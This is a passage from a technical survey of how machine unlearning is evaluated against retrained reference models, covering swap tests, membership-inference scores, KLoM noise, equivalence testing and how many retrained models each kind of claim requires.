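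Exact retraining always scores 1. A retrained model depends only on the retain set, which is the same in both runs, so the distribution of retrained models is also the same. If the attacker labels a share p of group 1 and a share q of group 2 as forgotten, its advantage is p − q in the first run and q − p in the second, where the groups swap roles, so the average is zero however biased the attacker is.

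Tu and colleagues illustrate this with six examples, A to F. Under a retrained model, an attacker gives the examples membership probabilities of 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8, and labels any example at 0.5 or above as forgotten. One imperfect unlearning method leaves every forgotten example's probability 0.1 too high, and a worse method leaves it 0.2 too high.

| Method | Advantage when A, B, C are forgotten | Advantage when D, E, F are forgotten | Average | Score |
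|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 | 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 too high | 2/3 − 2/3 = 0 | 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| 0.2 too high | 3/3 − 2/3 = 1/3 | 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

A simpler correction would be to run the test once and subtract the retrained model's result. This fails when D, E and F are the forget set, because all three methods then have an advantage of 1/3 and every difference is zero. The swap test ranks the methods correctly because B and C, the only examples close enough to the cutoff to cross it, are each in the forget set once.

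The same idea would work on BookMIA. Exchanging the groups would change the retrained Qwen models' AUC from 0.257 to 0.743, and the two values average 0.5. But the evaluator would have to fine-tune a second original model on the comparison texts and then unlearn them. Half of the result would then come from deleting texts that nobody had asked to remove, which matters if the real forget set is unusual.

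The guarantee holds for averages over training randomness, so measured scores can differ slightly from 1. On CIFAR-10, retraining scored between 0.993 and 0.998. Without differentially private training, the best approximate method, SSD, scored 0.888, and the original model with no unlearning scored 0.587.

That last figure is high for a model that has forgotten nothing, and Tu and colleagues attribute it partly to weak attacks. An attack that labels every example "forgotten" has zero advantage in both runs, so it would give every method a perfect score. The swap test corrects for a poor comparison group but cannot make a weak attack more sensitive.

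### Thresholds that retraining cannot meet

Yang and Yeung applied their own pass marks to retrained models and found that the marks were wrong. They tested nine small language models with five seeds each, 45 combinations in all. To pass, a model had to pass the screen for leftover knowledge, have a loss of at most 0.5 nats on the four invented facts it was supposed to keep, and pass a "round-trip" check. For this check, they taught the model the forgotten facts again, then measured how far its predictions on the retained facts and ordinary text were from the original model's, again with a limit of 0.5 nats.

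The retrained reference met all the requirements in only one of the 45 combinations. It passed the screen in 43, the limit on retained facts in 11 and the round trip in 7. Only 3 of 820 unlearned models met all the requirements, but the reference's failures make this weaker evidence against the unlearning methods than it first appeared.

The reason is visible in the original model, whose loss on the retained facts was above the limit in 41 combinations even though it had learned those facts and unlearned nothing. Its median loss was 1.20 nats, or a probability of about 30% for the right answer, while the limit of 0.5 nats requires about 61%. The original also failed its own round trip in 31 combinations, because teaching it facts it already knew still changed its predictions. With only 15 steps of reteaching, three of the five model families were below the limit.

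Yang and Yeung then set new limits relative to the retrained and original models, with tolerances based on the differences among rebuilt references, typically 0.93 nats. Under these limits, 38 of the 820 unlearned models passed, spread over 15 combinations. But 29 of the 38 belonged to the Qwen family, which had the widest tolerance, 2.92 nats, because its retrained references varied most. When the tightest family tolerance, 0.82 nats, was applied to every model, only 4 passed. A noisy reference makes a test easier to pass, so evaluators should report the tolerance along with the number of passes.

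A pass mark can also be wrong because it requires the model to do badly on the deleted examples. In *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict crystal properties. They call a retrained model's expected error on a deleted record the "deletion floor". This floor can be low because materials databases contain many similar compounds, such as ones that share a lattice and differ by one element.

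They first measured this effect on artificial data containing families of similar records. When they deleted the only member of a family, the retrained model's squared error on it was typically 33% of the original model's average error on test data. This fell to 4% when one relative remained and 2% when 15 did. Larger families also made the whole dataset larger, which may have contributed to the improvement, but errors on isolated records stayed higher throughout.

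A test that requires a large error on such records conflicts with defining unlearning as matching retraining. If error is measured on a scale from 0 to 1 and δ = 0, the average error after unlearning can be at most e^ε times the average after retraining. When retrained models have an average error of 0.1 and the test requires 0.5, any method that passes needs an ε of at least log 5, or about 1.6. An ε of that size allows a tester to tell unlearned models from retrained ones with an error rate as low as 17%, by the formula for equal error rates given earlier.

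### Measurements that miss the deletion

Polat and colleagues also measured the original model's error on the deleted records. They used ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty on large weights, to predict the formation energies of 44,344 crystal structures from the Materials Project, a public database. Over 200 separate deletions, the original model's squared error on the deleted record was typically 93% of the retrained model's. Fine-tuning, random relabelling and a Newton-style update, which uses the curvature of the loss, all gave ratios within half a percentage point of that. This error alone therefore hardly distinguishes these methods from leaving the original model unchanged.

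Gradient ascent was easy to distinguish, but only because it overshot. It raised the error to about three times the retrained model's and made predictions on test data 8% worse.

A small error after deletion doesn't mean that the record had little influence. Apart from a small correction for the size of the dataset, ridge regression obeys

error after retraining = original error ÷ (1 − h),

where h, the leverage, measures how strongly a record pulls the prediction towards its own value. With an original error of 0.02 and a leverage of 0.8, the retrained error is 0.10, so deletion moves the prediction by 0.08. With an original error of 0.30 and a leverage of 0.1, the retrained error is 0.33 but the prediction moves by only 0.03. The first record is easier to predict after deletion, even though deleting it changes more.

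Polat and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared a more flexible model with a simpler one on the same 200 records. After retraining, the flexible model had the lower error for 132 records, but deletion changed its prediction more than the simpler model's for 172. They recommend reporting the change in prediction as well as the error. One weakness of their reference is that it kept the original model's data scaling, which had been computed using the deleted records. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (2026) advises evaluators to treat preprocessing as part of the model, and a control meant to be free of the forget set should follow that advice.

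An evaluator can measure sensitivity before testing any unlearning method by training several original and several retrained models. *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (2026) uses the statistic

d′ = (average forget-set loss of retrained models − average forget-set loss of original models) ÷ pooled standard deviation across seeds.

If the average losses are 1.03 and 1.00 and the standard deviation is 0.02, then d′ is 1.5. If the losses are normally distributed with equal variance, the best cutoff would identify a single model correctly 77% of the time. If d′ is close to zero, the loss cannot separate even the two controls, so it cannot be used to tell whether an unlearning method worked.

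The wording of the questions can also make a test insensitive. Many evaluations of language models check whether the unlearned model matches the retrained one on the phrasings used in training. When Yang and Yeung tried new phrasings on unlearned models that had passed such a check, the loss on forgotten facts was 2.82 nats below the level for facts the models had never learned, which made the right answers about 17 times as likely as they would be at that level. Methods that train against particular sentences seem to suppress mainly those sentences. The screen for leftover knowledge, which uses new phrasings, rejected 77% to 87% of the models unlearned this way.

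An early version of that screen could not reject any model. It ranked a model's losses on four forgotten facts and four never-learned ones, then tested whether the forgotten facts had unusually low losses. Four of eight facts can be chosen in 70 ways, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/70, or 0.014. With 20 unlearned models to test, the correction for multiple testing required a p-value of 0.0025 or less, so the screen passed all 820 models. With 16 never-learned facts instead of four, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4,845, and the screen rejected 498 models. A retrained model would have passed either version, so only testing the original model could expose this fault. The improved screen rejected the original in all 45 combinations.

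### Deletions that predictions do not show

Yong and colleagues found that an unlearned model can pass tests on its outputs while its internal activations still carry recoverable traces of the forget set. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied retrained models, where the deletion is certain. They trained 502 image classifiers on photographs of pets or aircraft and tried to detect from each retrained model which photograph was missing from its training data.

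With predictions alone, the evaluator missed many of the deletions. The evaluator then examined the 512 activations just before the final layer. Apart from a shift common to all the classes, only 36 directions in that space affect the pet classifier's predictions. For 7.8% of the photographs, the evaluator could detect the deletion only by including directions outside those 36. For example, the deletion of a cocker spaniel photograph first became detectable with 256 dimensions.

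This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because only one model had trained without each photograph. A rule with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 5% of the photographs even if deletion left no trace, and the researchers tried ten different numbers of dimensions. For the cocker spaniel, the false alarm rate on 50 control models was 4% at 256 dimensions but exceeded the 5% limit at 384 or more. Deletions that the test never detected may have had no appreciable effect on the model.

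Luo and colleagues give a clearer demonstration on an artificial task. They train a small model to produce every combination of 16 colours and 16 shapes equally often, then retrain it without one combination, such as the red circle. The evaluator has to identify the missing combination from 1,020 outputs. Counting colours and shapes separately hardly helps, because the expected number of red outputs falls only from 64 to 60, with a standard deviation of about 8. Counting combinations works much better, because each combination in the training data appears four times on average and is absent by chance only 1.8% of the time.

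A deletion counts as covered if the test detects it at least 90% of the time and raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for each of the other 255 deletions. Using the same outputs, the test covered none of the 256 deletions with separate counts and all of them with counts of combinations.

A poor threshold can make the test fail even when the counts are right. When the evaluator drew 8,192 outputs instead of 1,020, a rule that flagged any combination with no appearances still covered all 256 deletions. A rule with a calibrated frequency cutoff detected every deletion but covered none, because each time its false alarm rate exceeded 5% for at least one other deletion. This is probably because calibration with the larger sample can set the average rate very close to 5%, so some of the 255 individual rates end up above it.

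Approximate unlearning did much worse than retraining on this simple task. With 1,020 outputs and the standard settings, the best method covered 16.5% of the deletions. Gradient ascent nearly eliminated the requested combination but also distorted the probabilities of the others. The test therefore detected every requested deletion but also gave false alarms about retained combinations, every time in the worst cases, so gradient ascent covered none of the deletions. Five configurations reached full coverage, but each took 800 training updates, as many as retraining from scratch.

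### A limit on linear tests

Luo and colleagues also prove that a test needs a minimum number of features to recognise many different deletions. Suppose there are n possible deletions, and the evaluator summarises the models before and after deletion i as a list of d features, vᵢ. The score for whether example j is gone is a weighted sum of those features:

Cᵢⱼ = wⱼ · vᵢ.

The score for j should be at least a when j really is the deleted example, and between −b and b when it is some other example. With ρ = b/a, the theorem states that

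d ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²).

To prove the bound, we divide the scores for each j by Cⱼⱼ, which gives a table with ones on its diagonal and entries no larger than ρ elsewhere. For any square table, the square of the diagonal's sum is at most the rank times the sum of the squared entries. Here the diagonal sums to n, the squared entries sum to at most n + n(n − 1)ρ², and the rank is at most d. Rearranging gives the bound.

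For 256 deletions, a test that does not respond at all to the wrong deletion needs 256 features. If responses of up to 10% are acceptable, it needs at least 73. As the number of deletions n grows, this lower bound levels off at 1/ρ², where ρ is the largest acceptable response. A second lower bound keeps rising in proportion to log n, provided that 1/√n ≤ ρ < 1/2.

The theorem covers only linear scores. Suppose 256 retrained models are evenly spaced around a circle, so that two features describe each one. A nonlinear score that checks whether a model is very close to a particular point can identify every deletion, but no set of weighted sums of the two features can, because neighbouring points get almost equal scores. U-LiRA and RULI use likelihood ratios, which are generally not linear, so the bound does not directly limit them. The bound also applies to a single set of features that has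 to serve every possible deletion, whereas many evaluations test only one forget set.

In the task with colours and shapes, separate counts provide 30 independent features. The bound then implies that some wrong deletion scores at least 17% as much as the right one. The measured figure was 77.5%, so the small number of features explains only part of the failure.

When a request covers several examples, evaluators also need a control model that has deleted only some of them. For requests to delete two examples, Luo and colleagues looked for the linear score that responds least to wrong deletions. The response could be as low as 14% of the full score when the wrong deletions shared no example with the request, but it was at least 43% when they included deletions of one of the two requested examples. An evaluator who leaves out these partial deletions may therefore accept a half-finished deletion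 as complete.

### Refits, updates and a joint verdict

Even a test that gives correct results for the retrained and original models can pass a model that unlearning has ruined. On BookMIA with the corrected comparison group, an aggressive combination of gradient ascent and descent gave an AUC of 0.501, closer to 0.5 than retraining's 0.523. But the model was badly damaged in all three seeds and had collapsed in two.

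Gulati and Wunder therefore also measure how far unlearning moves the average loss on the forget set towards its retrained value:

shift = (unlearned loss − original loss) ÷ (retrained loss − original loss).

If the original loss is 2.0, the retrained loss 2.5 and the unlearned loss 2.3, the shift is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Two controls measure how much the loss moves when nothing is deleted. One repeats the original fine-tuning on all the data with new randomness. The other gives the original model a routine update on 200 new texts.

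| Model | Shift on ArxivMIA | Shift on BookMIA |
|---|---|---|
| Refit on all the data | 0.001 | −0.008 |
| Original plus routine update | 0.132 | 0.063 |
| Retrained | 1 | 1 |
| Retrained plus routine update | 0.911 | 0.947 |

In the refits, training randomness had little effect on the average loss over 200 texts, though it could still matter for individual texts. On ArxivMIA, the routine update deleted nothing but still moved the original model 13% of the way towards the retrained model, so a small shift in that direction is not evidence of forgetting.

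An unlearned model passes the full audit only if it meets all of these conditions:

- an AUC between 0.45 and 0.55
- a shift of at least 0.5 on the forget set and no more than 0.2 in either direction on the retain set
- an increase of at most 10% in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on both retained and held-out texts
- no numerical breakdown during unlearning

Gulati and Wunder apply the conditions separately to the model from each of three seeds. A method passes if all three models pass and fails if all three fail; otherwise, the result is inconclusive. They avoid averages because good results from one seed could hide bad results from another. With one setting of gradient ascent and descent, the average shift and average perplexity both met the limits, but only one of the three models met both, and none had an acceptable AUC.

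On ArxivMIA with Llama, the retrained model passed with all three seeds. No tested setting of gradient ascent with descent, NPO with retain-set training, or SCRUB passed. Four settings of gradient ascent with descent had an average AUC in the accepted range, but they multiplied perplexity on the retained texts by at least 12.7. These results apply only to small models and the settings tried.

Retraining passes part of this audit by construction, because its own shift on the forget set is defined as 1. The retrained models took 150 training steps, compared with 186 for the originals, because their dataset was smaller, so some of the difference in loss may come from less training rather than the missing texts. The AUC limits are centred on 0.5, but the retrained models averaged 0.474. A method at 0.54 therefore passes and one at 0.44 fails, although 0.44 is closer to the retrained average.

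Yang and Yeung added a control that only imitates forgetting. They subtracted 10 from the original model's raw scores for the forgotten answers, which makes those answers very unlikely but leaves the knowledge in the weights. Their screen for leftover knowledge passed this model in 28 of the 45 combinations. All their output-based checks together, with the recalibrated limits, still passed it in 12. They note that teaching the facts again would reveal that the knowledge was still there, because the model recovers them at once.

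### A test that retraining should fail

A retrained model can fail a valid test. Gulati and Wunder also used the original and retrained models together to identify which of the original training texts the developer had deleted. The loss on deleted texts rises after retraining, so the change in loss separated them from retained texts almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.99. Neel and colleagues pointed out this limitation of exact unlearning.

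Even with such a high AUC, most of the flagged texts can be retained ones. With one deleted text for every 100 retained, a rule that flags 95% of the deleted texts and 1% of the retained ones produces 0.95 correct flags for every false one, so only 49% of its flags are correct. Gulati and Wunder estimated that 37% to 79% of flags would be correct for their two best detectors at that ratio.

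## How many retrained models an evaluation needs

The number of retrained models an evaluator needs depends on the conclusion they want to support. One can be enough to show that a method leaves forget accuracy 20 points too high, but showing that a method closely matches retraining can take thousands. The calculations below assume independent models, meaning that each retrained model has its own training seed and each unlearned model starts from its own original model, unless several runs deliberately share an original model.

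### Estimating an average

Suppose forget accuracy varies among retrained models with a standard deviation of σ. The average of n models then has a standard deviation of σ/√n. A 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true average in 95% of repeated experiments, extends 1.96 of these standard deviations on either side. For an interval of width W, the evaluator needs

n = (3.92 × σ/W)².

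With σ = 1 point and W = 1 point, n is 15.4, so the evaluator needs 16 retrained models. Halving the width roughly quadruples the number, to 62.

This formula treats σ as known. An evaluator who estimates σ from the same retrained models needs about 18 models instead of 16, and estimating σ widens the interval much more when there are very few models. With two models, the interval extends 9 estimated standard deviations on either side of the average. With three it extends 2.5, with five 1.2 and with ten 0.7. An evaluator with only one model can't estimate σ from it and has to use an estimate from earlier experiments on similar models.

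Most evaluators want to estimate the gap between the averages of unlearned and retrained models, and both averages add noise to the estimate. If both groups have a standard deviation of 1 point, a confidence interval 1 point wide requires 31 models of each kind. If one group varies more, the evaluator should make more models of that kind. With standard deviations of 1 point for retrained models and 3 for unlearned ones, 62 retrained and 185 unlearned models give an interval of the same width. Equal groups would need 154 of each, or 61 more models in total.

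Lanyon and colleagues give a rule for dividing computation between original models and unlearning runs. Let T be the time to train one original model, and U the time for one unlearning run and its evaluation. With the two variances defined earlier, the best number of unlearning runs from each original model is

J = √(σ²(unlearn)/σ²(train) × T/U),

rounded up. With a fixed budget, the evaluator then trains as many original models as the budget allows. For a fixed interval width, the number of original models is

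I = (3.92/W)² × (σ²(train) + σ²(unlearn)/J).

For the Random Labels method on the task of removing a narrow class, training contributed a variance of 7.2 and unlearning 43.4. Training took about 990 seconds, and unlearning with evaluation took about 200. The rule gives J = 6 unlearning runs per original model, so a 1-point interval needs 222 original models and about 135 hours of computation. With only one unlearning run per model, it would need 778 original models and 257 hours. Repeating the unlearning run doesn't help for a deterministic method like SSD, so J is 1.

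Lanyon and colleagues estimate that a 1-point interval for forget accuracy on whole classes takes an average of 45 original models for Bad Teacher, which trains the model to imitate a deliberately incompetent network on the forget set, and 736 for UNSIR. The standard deviations across the ten tasks are 58 and 851. Both are larger than the averages, so a few difficult tasks account for much of the total and neither average is a good guide to a new task. Random Labels needs only one original model for whole classes by this formula, but an average of 224 for narrow ones. Retain accuracy is much steadier, and one or two original models are enough for all three methods when they remove whole classes.

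With a 2-point interval, the averages fall to 12 for Bad Teacher and 184 for UNSIR. That precision is probably enough for most papers, because many methods differ from the retrained accuracy by more than 2 points.

An evaluator planning a new experiment has to estimate the variances from a pilot study, which can be misleading. If the scores are normally distributed, with five seeds the true variance could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to eight times the estimate, and the required number of models is just as uncertain. With 20 seeds, the range narrows to between 0.6 and 2.1 times. Lanyon and colleagues also warn that the normal approximation may fail for accuracies near 0% or 100%. For example, if five models all misclassify every example of the forgotten class, the estimated variance is zero and the formula implies that no more models are needed, although a sixth might get some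 right. Lanyon and colleagues suggest transforming the accuracies first or using an interval designed for proportions.

### Testing individual photographs

An average can be precise while the results for single photographs remain uncertain. To test one photograph, an evaluator can record the confidence of every retrained and unlearned model and rank the values. If unlearning is exact, every assignment of the labels "retrained" and "unlearned" to the ranked values is equally likely. With n retrained and m unlearned models, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is therefore

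n! × m!/(n + m)!,

which is 1 divided by the number of ways to split the models into two groups of those sizes.

With one retrained and 19 unlearned models, the smallest p-value the test can give is 1/20, or 0.05. It reaches this usual threshold only if the retrained model's confidence lies beyond that of all 19 unlearned models in the expected direction. Three retrained and three unlearned models give the same minimum, with six models instead of 20.

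Yang and Yeung prove the corresponding limit for tests that rank facts instead of models. They could add more never-learned facts without further training, but an evaluator who ranks models needs a full training run for each additional retrained model.

Testing many photographs requires more models. For 1,000 photographs, the standard correction for multiple tests divides 0.05 by 1,000, so the p-value for any one photograph has to be 0.00005 or lower. That requires at least 20,000 ways to split the models into two groups. Eight models of each kind give 12,870 and nine give 48,620, so equal groups need at least nine each. With only one retrained model, the evaluator would need 19,999 unlearned ones. A second retrained model reduces that to 199, and a third to 48.

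With nine models in each group, a significant result is possible but not likely. A test for differences in either direction could then reject only if the two groups' confidences did not overlap at all. If those confidences follow bell curves centered three standard deviations apart, an attacker could identify a model's group 93% of the time, but nine models from each group would be completely separate only about half the time. The evaluator needs roughly 50 to 60 models of each kind to detect a shift of one standard deviation on a particular photograph 80% of the time with the same correction.

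A developer may have only one unlearned model and want to know whether its confidence in a photograph is unusual for a retrained model. If the unlearned model came from the reference distribution, its confidence would fall outside the range of n retrained models with probability 2/(n + 1). With three retrained models, this happens half the time, so a result outside their range is little evidence of a mismatch. Reducing the probability to 5% takes 39 retrained models, or 19 if the developer looks for an unusual value in only one direction. A result inside the range is only weak evidence of a match, because a method can also differ from retraining by producing typical values too often.

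Reusing one original model can greatly raise the false alarm rate of these tests. Suppose a deterministic unlearning method matches the reference distribution exactly when it starts from many different original models. Running it 19 times from one of them gives 19 identical confidences. A retrained model's confidence falls below all of them half the time, so a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 50%.

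### Lower bounds on ε

To support a claim about ε, an evaluator has to limit how often an attack would make mistakes on new models. Suppose an attack makes no mistakes on N retrained and N unlearned models. Its true error rates are probably not zero. The highest rate that would still produce no errors in N models 5% of the time is

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/N),

so u is a one-sided 95% upper limit on that error rate. With δ = 0, putting this limit into the earlier formula for both rates gives a lower bound on ε of log((1 − u)/u). No attack can support a higher bound with the same number of models.

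Each limit holds with 95% confidence, but the chance that both hold is about 90%. Using 0.025 instead of 0.05 in the formula restores 95% confidence in the pair. The table gives the highest supportable ε with and without this correction.

| Models of each kind | Limit on each error rate | Highest supportable ε | After correcting for two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 0.20 | none |
| 10 | 25.9% | 1.05 | 0.81 |
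| 100 | 3.0% | 3.49 | 3.28 |
| 512 | 0.6% | 5.14 | 4.93 |
| 1,024 | 0.3% | 5.83 | 5.62 |

With five models of each kind, even a perfect attack therefore cannot give a positive lower bound after the correction. A lower bound of 1 needs at least 12 models of each kind, a bound of 3 needs at least 76, and a bound of 5 needs at least 550.

An attack that makes some errors supports a smaller bound on ε. With ten errors of each kind among 100 models per side, the point estimate of ε is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. The corrected upper limit on each error rate is 17.6%, so the supported bound is 1.5. With the same error rates in 1,000 models per side, the bound rises to 2.0. The largest finite estimate possible in the unlearning competition is about 6.2, but the corresponding confidence bound would be about 4.5.

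These bounds are valid only if the evaluator chose the attack before seeing the models used to measure its errors. Suppose unlearning is exact and the evaluator tries every cutoff on ten unlearned and ten retrained models. There is a 25% chance that the four highest confidences come from three unlearned models and one retrained model. With a cutoff just below those four, the estimate of ε is log 3, or about 1.1, although the true value is zero.

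Adding models does not remove this problem. With 512 models of each kind, the same pattern still has about a 25% chance of appearing among the four highest values, and the ratio is still three to one. Under the competition's scoring, that photograph would receive 0.5 points instead of 2. An evaluator could avoid such estimates by using confidence limits or by ignoring cutoffs with only a few errors. Comparing two separate groups of retrained models would also show what score exact unlearning gets.

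Triantafillou and colleagues chose each cutoff on 1,024 models of each kind and measured its errors on another 1,024. A cutoff that produced errors on the first set could produce none on the second, which would leave ε undefined. To avoid error rates of zero, they smoothed the second set's distribution by replacing each value with a small bump, but the estimate for an extreme cutoff then depends partly on the width of the bumps.

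### The noise in KLoM

KLoM compares two estimated distributions, so it is positive even when the true distributions are identical. The size of this error is easiest to calculate if the evaluator fits a bell curve to the margins of n retrained models and another to those of m unlearned ones. Errors in the two means add about ½(1/n + 1/m) to the divergence on average, and errors in the two standard deviations add the same again. The total is about

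1/n + 1/m.

With 100 unlearned and 100 retrained models, exact unlearning would have an average KLoM of about 0.02, and 95% of photographs would score below about 0.06. With ten of each, these figures are 0.2 and 0.6. A real shift of half a standard deviation gives a KLoM of 0.125, which would be distinguishable from noise with 100 models of each kind but not with ten.

Georgiev and colleagues sort the margins into a histogram with 20 bins instead of fitting bell curves. This works for distributions of any shape but is noisier. When all the bins are well filled, the average error is about (k − 1)/2 × (1/n + 1/m), where k is the number of bins the models occupy and n and m are the numbers of models of each kind. With 100 models of each kind, the error is about 0.04 for five bins and 0.19 for twenty.

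Empty bins add more error. When only one group has models in a bin, Georgiev and colleagues set the other group's probability there to 0.00001, since KLoM could otherwise be infinite. If one of 100 retrained models falls in a bin with no unlearned models, that bin alone adds 0.01 × log(0.01/0.00001), or 0.07, to KLoM. The constant also caps KLoM at about 12, so very high scores do not measure how far apart two distributions are.

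Evaluators should also place the bins where the margins lie. Georgiev and colleagues clip margins to the range from −100 to 100. Twenty equal bins across that range would each be 10 wide, too coarse to detect a fall in margin from 6 to 3.5.

In *Data-Unlearn-Bench*, Rinberg, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) tested how the number of models affects KLoM by comparing original with retrained models on eight CIFAR-10 forget sets. They used between 2 and 100 models of each kind and concluded that 100 is enough. With two of each, one retrained model in a bin that the unlearned models do not occupy adds 0.5 × log(0.5/0.00001), or 5.4, to KLoM, so tiny samples can make a good match look like a severe failure. Because the original and retrained models really do differ, the experiment did not directly measure the error for exact unlearning. Comparing one half of the retrained models with the other would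 do so.

### Showing that two groups are close

Many researchers want to show that a method matches retraining, which requires a different test from showing that it fails. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because the test may have used too few models. For example, 322 unlearned models passed Yang and Yeung's screen for leftover knowledge, but only 28% of them were statistically equivalent to the never-learned level within a tolerance of 0.93 nats.

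To show that the groups are close, an evaluator first has to choose a tolerance. The evaluator then usually computes a 90% confidence interval for the gap and accepts the groups as close only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance. If the true gap is as large as the tolerance, the chance of wrongly accepting the groups as close is at most 5%.

Suppose forget accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 point among both retrained and unlearned models. Three models of each kind are almost always enough to detect a gap of 5 points. To have an 80% chance of showing that the gap is less than half a point, an evaluation needs 69 models of each kind even if the true gap is zero, and 198 if it is a quarter of a point. No number of models can show that the gap is exactly zero, because every confidence interval has some width.

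Showing that ε is small is harder still. Suppose 3% of both retrained and unlearned classifiers mistake a particular truck for a frog. An evaluator would need about 55,000 models of each kind to show, with the same reliability, that the two probabilities differ by a factor of at most e^0.1. That result would cover only one mistake on one photograph, whereas the definition covers every possible set of models. Such experiments can therefore show that a method's ε is large, but showing that it is small requires a mathematical proof.

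Estimating how often rare failures occur also requires many unlearning runs. If none of 299 runs fails, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs would. With 100 runs and no failures, the limit is 3%. The evaluator still needs retrained models, in addition to these runs, to decide what counts as a failure.

### Reusing models in the competition

In their main experiments, Triantafillou and colleagues used 1,024 unlearned and 1,024 retrained models for each estimate of the forgetting score, and they usually made 20 estimates to calculate a confidence interval. They also compared several ways to reduce the computation.

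Their most reliable design, called Full, trains new original and retrained models for every estimate. Reuse-N-N trains 1,024 of each once and repeats only the unlearning. Reuse-N-1 also reuses one set of retrained models, but starts every unlearning run from the same original model. The bootstrap design trains a pool of original and retrained models and unlearns each original once. For each estimate, it then draws random samples of 1,024 from the pool with replacement. The table gives the training required for 20 estimates.

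| Design | Original models | Retrained models | Total training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 20,480 | 20,480 | 40,960 |
| Bootstrap with a pool of 8,192 | 8,192 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| Reuse-N-N | 1,024 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Reuse-N-1 | 1 | 1,024 | 1,025 |

Full, Reuse-N-N and the bootstrap gave similar scores and ranked the methods in the same order, but Reuse-N-N required only a twentieth of the training that Full did. Triantafillou and colleagues used Reuse-N-N with 512 models of each kind when they tuned the published methods, and used it again for the dataset of handwritten characters.

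Fanchuan, an entry that adds no random noise to the weights, scored too low under Reuse-N-1. Its unlearned models vary less when they all start from the same original model, so they cannot cover the full range of retrained models. Methods that reset or disturb many weights add more variation of their own, so their scores are affected less. The competition used Reuse-N-1 with 512 unlearned and 512 retrained models, and calculated each score only once. Its leaderboard may therefore have undervalued methods like Fanchuan.

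Reusing models also makes confidence intervals too narrow. In Reuse-N-N, all 20 estimates share the same original and retrained models, so their spread reflects only the unlearning seeds. If those 1,024 retrained models are unusual, every estimate has the same error. This matters more for a claim about one method's true score than for a ranking, because every method in a ranking is compared against the same reference.

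The bootstrap has a related weakness, because drawing from the pool again adds no new models. Triantafillou and colleagues found that larger pools brought the results closer to Full, while taking more samples from the same pool did not help. A sample of 1,024 drawn from a pool of 1,024 contains only about 63% of the pool's models. Any particular extreme model is therefore missing from about 37% of samples, and estimates of ε often depend on a few extreme models. When the pool has 8,192 models, about 94% of the models in a sample of 1,024 are different.

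They also varied the number of models used to measure an attack's errors. More models gave slightly lower forgetting scores, but the differences were well within the confidence intervals and the ranking stayed the same. But they always chose the cutoffs using 1,024 separate models of each kind, so the experiment supports using fewer models only for the final measurement.

Even hundreds of models were not enough for a different measure. Triantafillou and colleagues ran a simple population membership test on 500 retrained models and 500 models from each unlearning method, and compared the test's average accuracy on the two groups. The confidence intervals were too wide to draw firm conclusions about how the gap in accuracy relates to their forgetting score. The number of models that is enough for one measure may therefore be too few for another.

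They acknowledge a more basic difficulty. If a developer has to train hundreds of models to check an approximate method before using it, retraining once would take far less compute. The developer could rely on someone else's evaluation, but would need good evidence that the method works equally well on new forget sets. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found that results for gradient ascent differed greatly between forget sets, so the developer cannot assume equal performance.

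### Sharing models across images and papers

U-LiRA reduces the amount of training needed by reusing the same networks for many photographs. Each network is trained on a random half of the data. The original study trained 256 networks. Georgiev and colleagues used 50 and unlearned 40 forget sets from each, which gave 2,000 unlearned models. Only about 25 of the 50 networks had trained on any given photograph, so the 2,000 unlearned models provide much less independent information than 2,000 separately trained models would.

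Georgiev and colleagues say that KLoM needs about 100 unlearning trials, compared with about 2,000 for U-LiRA. But training usually takes longer than unlearning, and KLoM needs 200 training runs for one forget set (100 original models and 100 retrained ones), compared with 50 in their U-LiRA experiment. The original models can be reused for every forget set, but each additional set needs another 100 retrained models, so nine forget sets take 1,000 training runs.

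Rinberg and colleagues argue that this extra training is worthwhile because U-LiRA averages results over many random forget sets, which can hide the effect of deleting similar photographs together. KLoM instead tests the exact set that the developer has to remove.

Their benchmark lets researchers share models that have already been trained. For CIFAR-10, it includes at least 100 original models and at least 100 retrained models for each of ten forget sets. For a 17-class subset of ImageNet, it includes at least 100 original models and at least 100 retrained models for each of three forget sets. In total, it provides at least 1,500 models and their margins. A researcher testing a new unlearning method has to run only the unlearning, normally 100 times for each forget set and choice of settings.

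A shared collection of retrained models also gives every paper that uses it the same sampling error. The average margin of 100 retrained models is typically off by a tenth of a standard deviation, and a method that happens to match this error will look slightly too good in all of those papers. The error is negligible when methods differ by whole standard deviations, but it could decide the ranking of two very good ones.

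Researchers can also tune their methods to the shared models, although Mavrothalassitis and colleagues warn against picking the best settings after seeing the final measure. A benchmark could keep half of the retrained models private for the final comparison, which would then use 50 retrained and 50 unlearned models. With bell-curve fits, this would raise the average KLoM for exact unlearning from 0.02 to about 0.04, which is still small.

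Shared models are useful only to researchers who study the same architecture, training recipe and forget sets. For language models, Rinberg and colleagues propose computing KLoM separately for each token of a text and averaging the results, again using 100 models on each side of the comparison. They have not tested this version.

### Numbers for each purpose

The numbers below apply when the models are independent. Those for average accuracy are also based on a standard deviation of 1 point in each group, and they grow with the square of that standard deviation.

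| Purpose | Minimum number | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out a deletion request by retraining | 1 retrained model | Copies of the deleted examples remain in the retain set |
| Expose a gap many times larger than retraining noise | 1 retrained model if the noise is known from similar models, otherwise about 3 of each kind | The failure may be peculiar to one original model |
| Estimate the average accuracy of retrained models with an interval 1 point wide | 16 retrained models, or 18 if their spread is unknown | Unlearned models may vary far more and need hundreds of runs |
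| Judge whether one unlearned model is unusual on one photograph | 19 retrained models for one direction, 39 for both | Checking many photographs without a correction |
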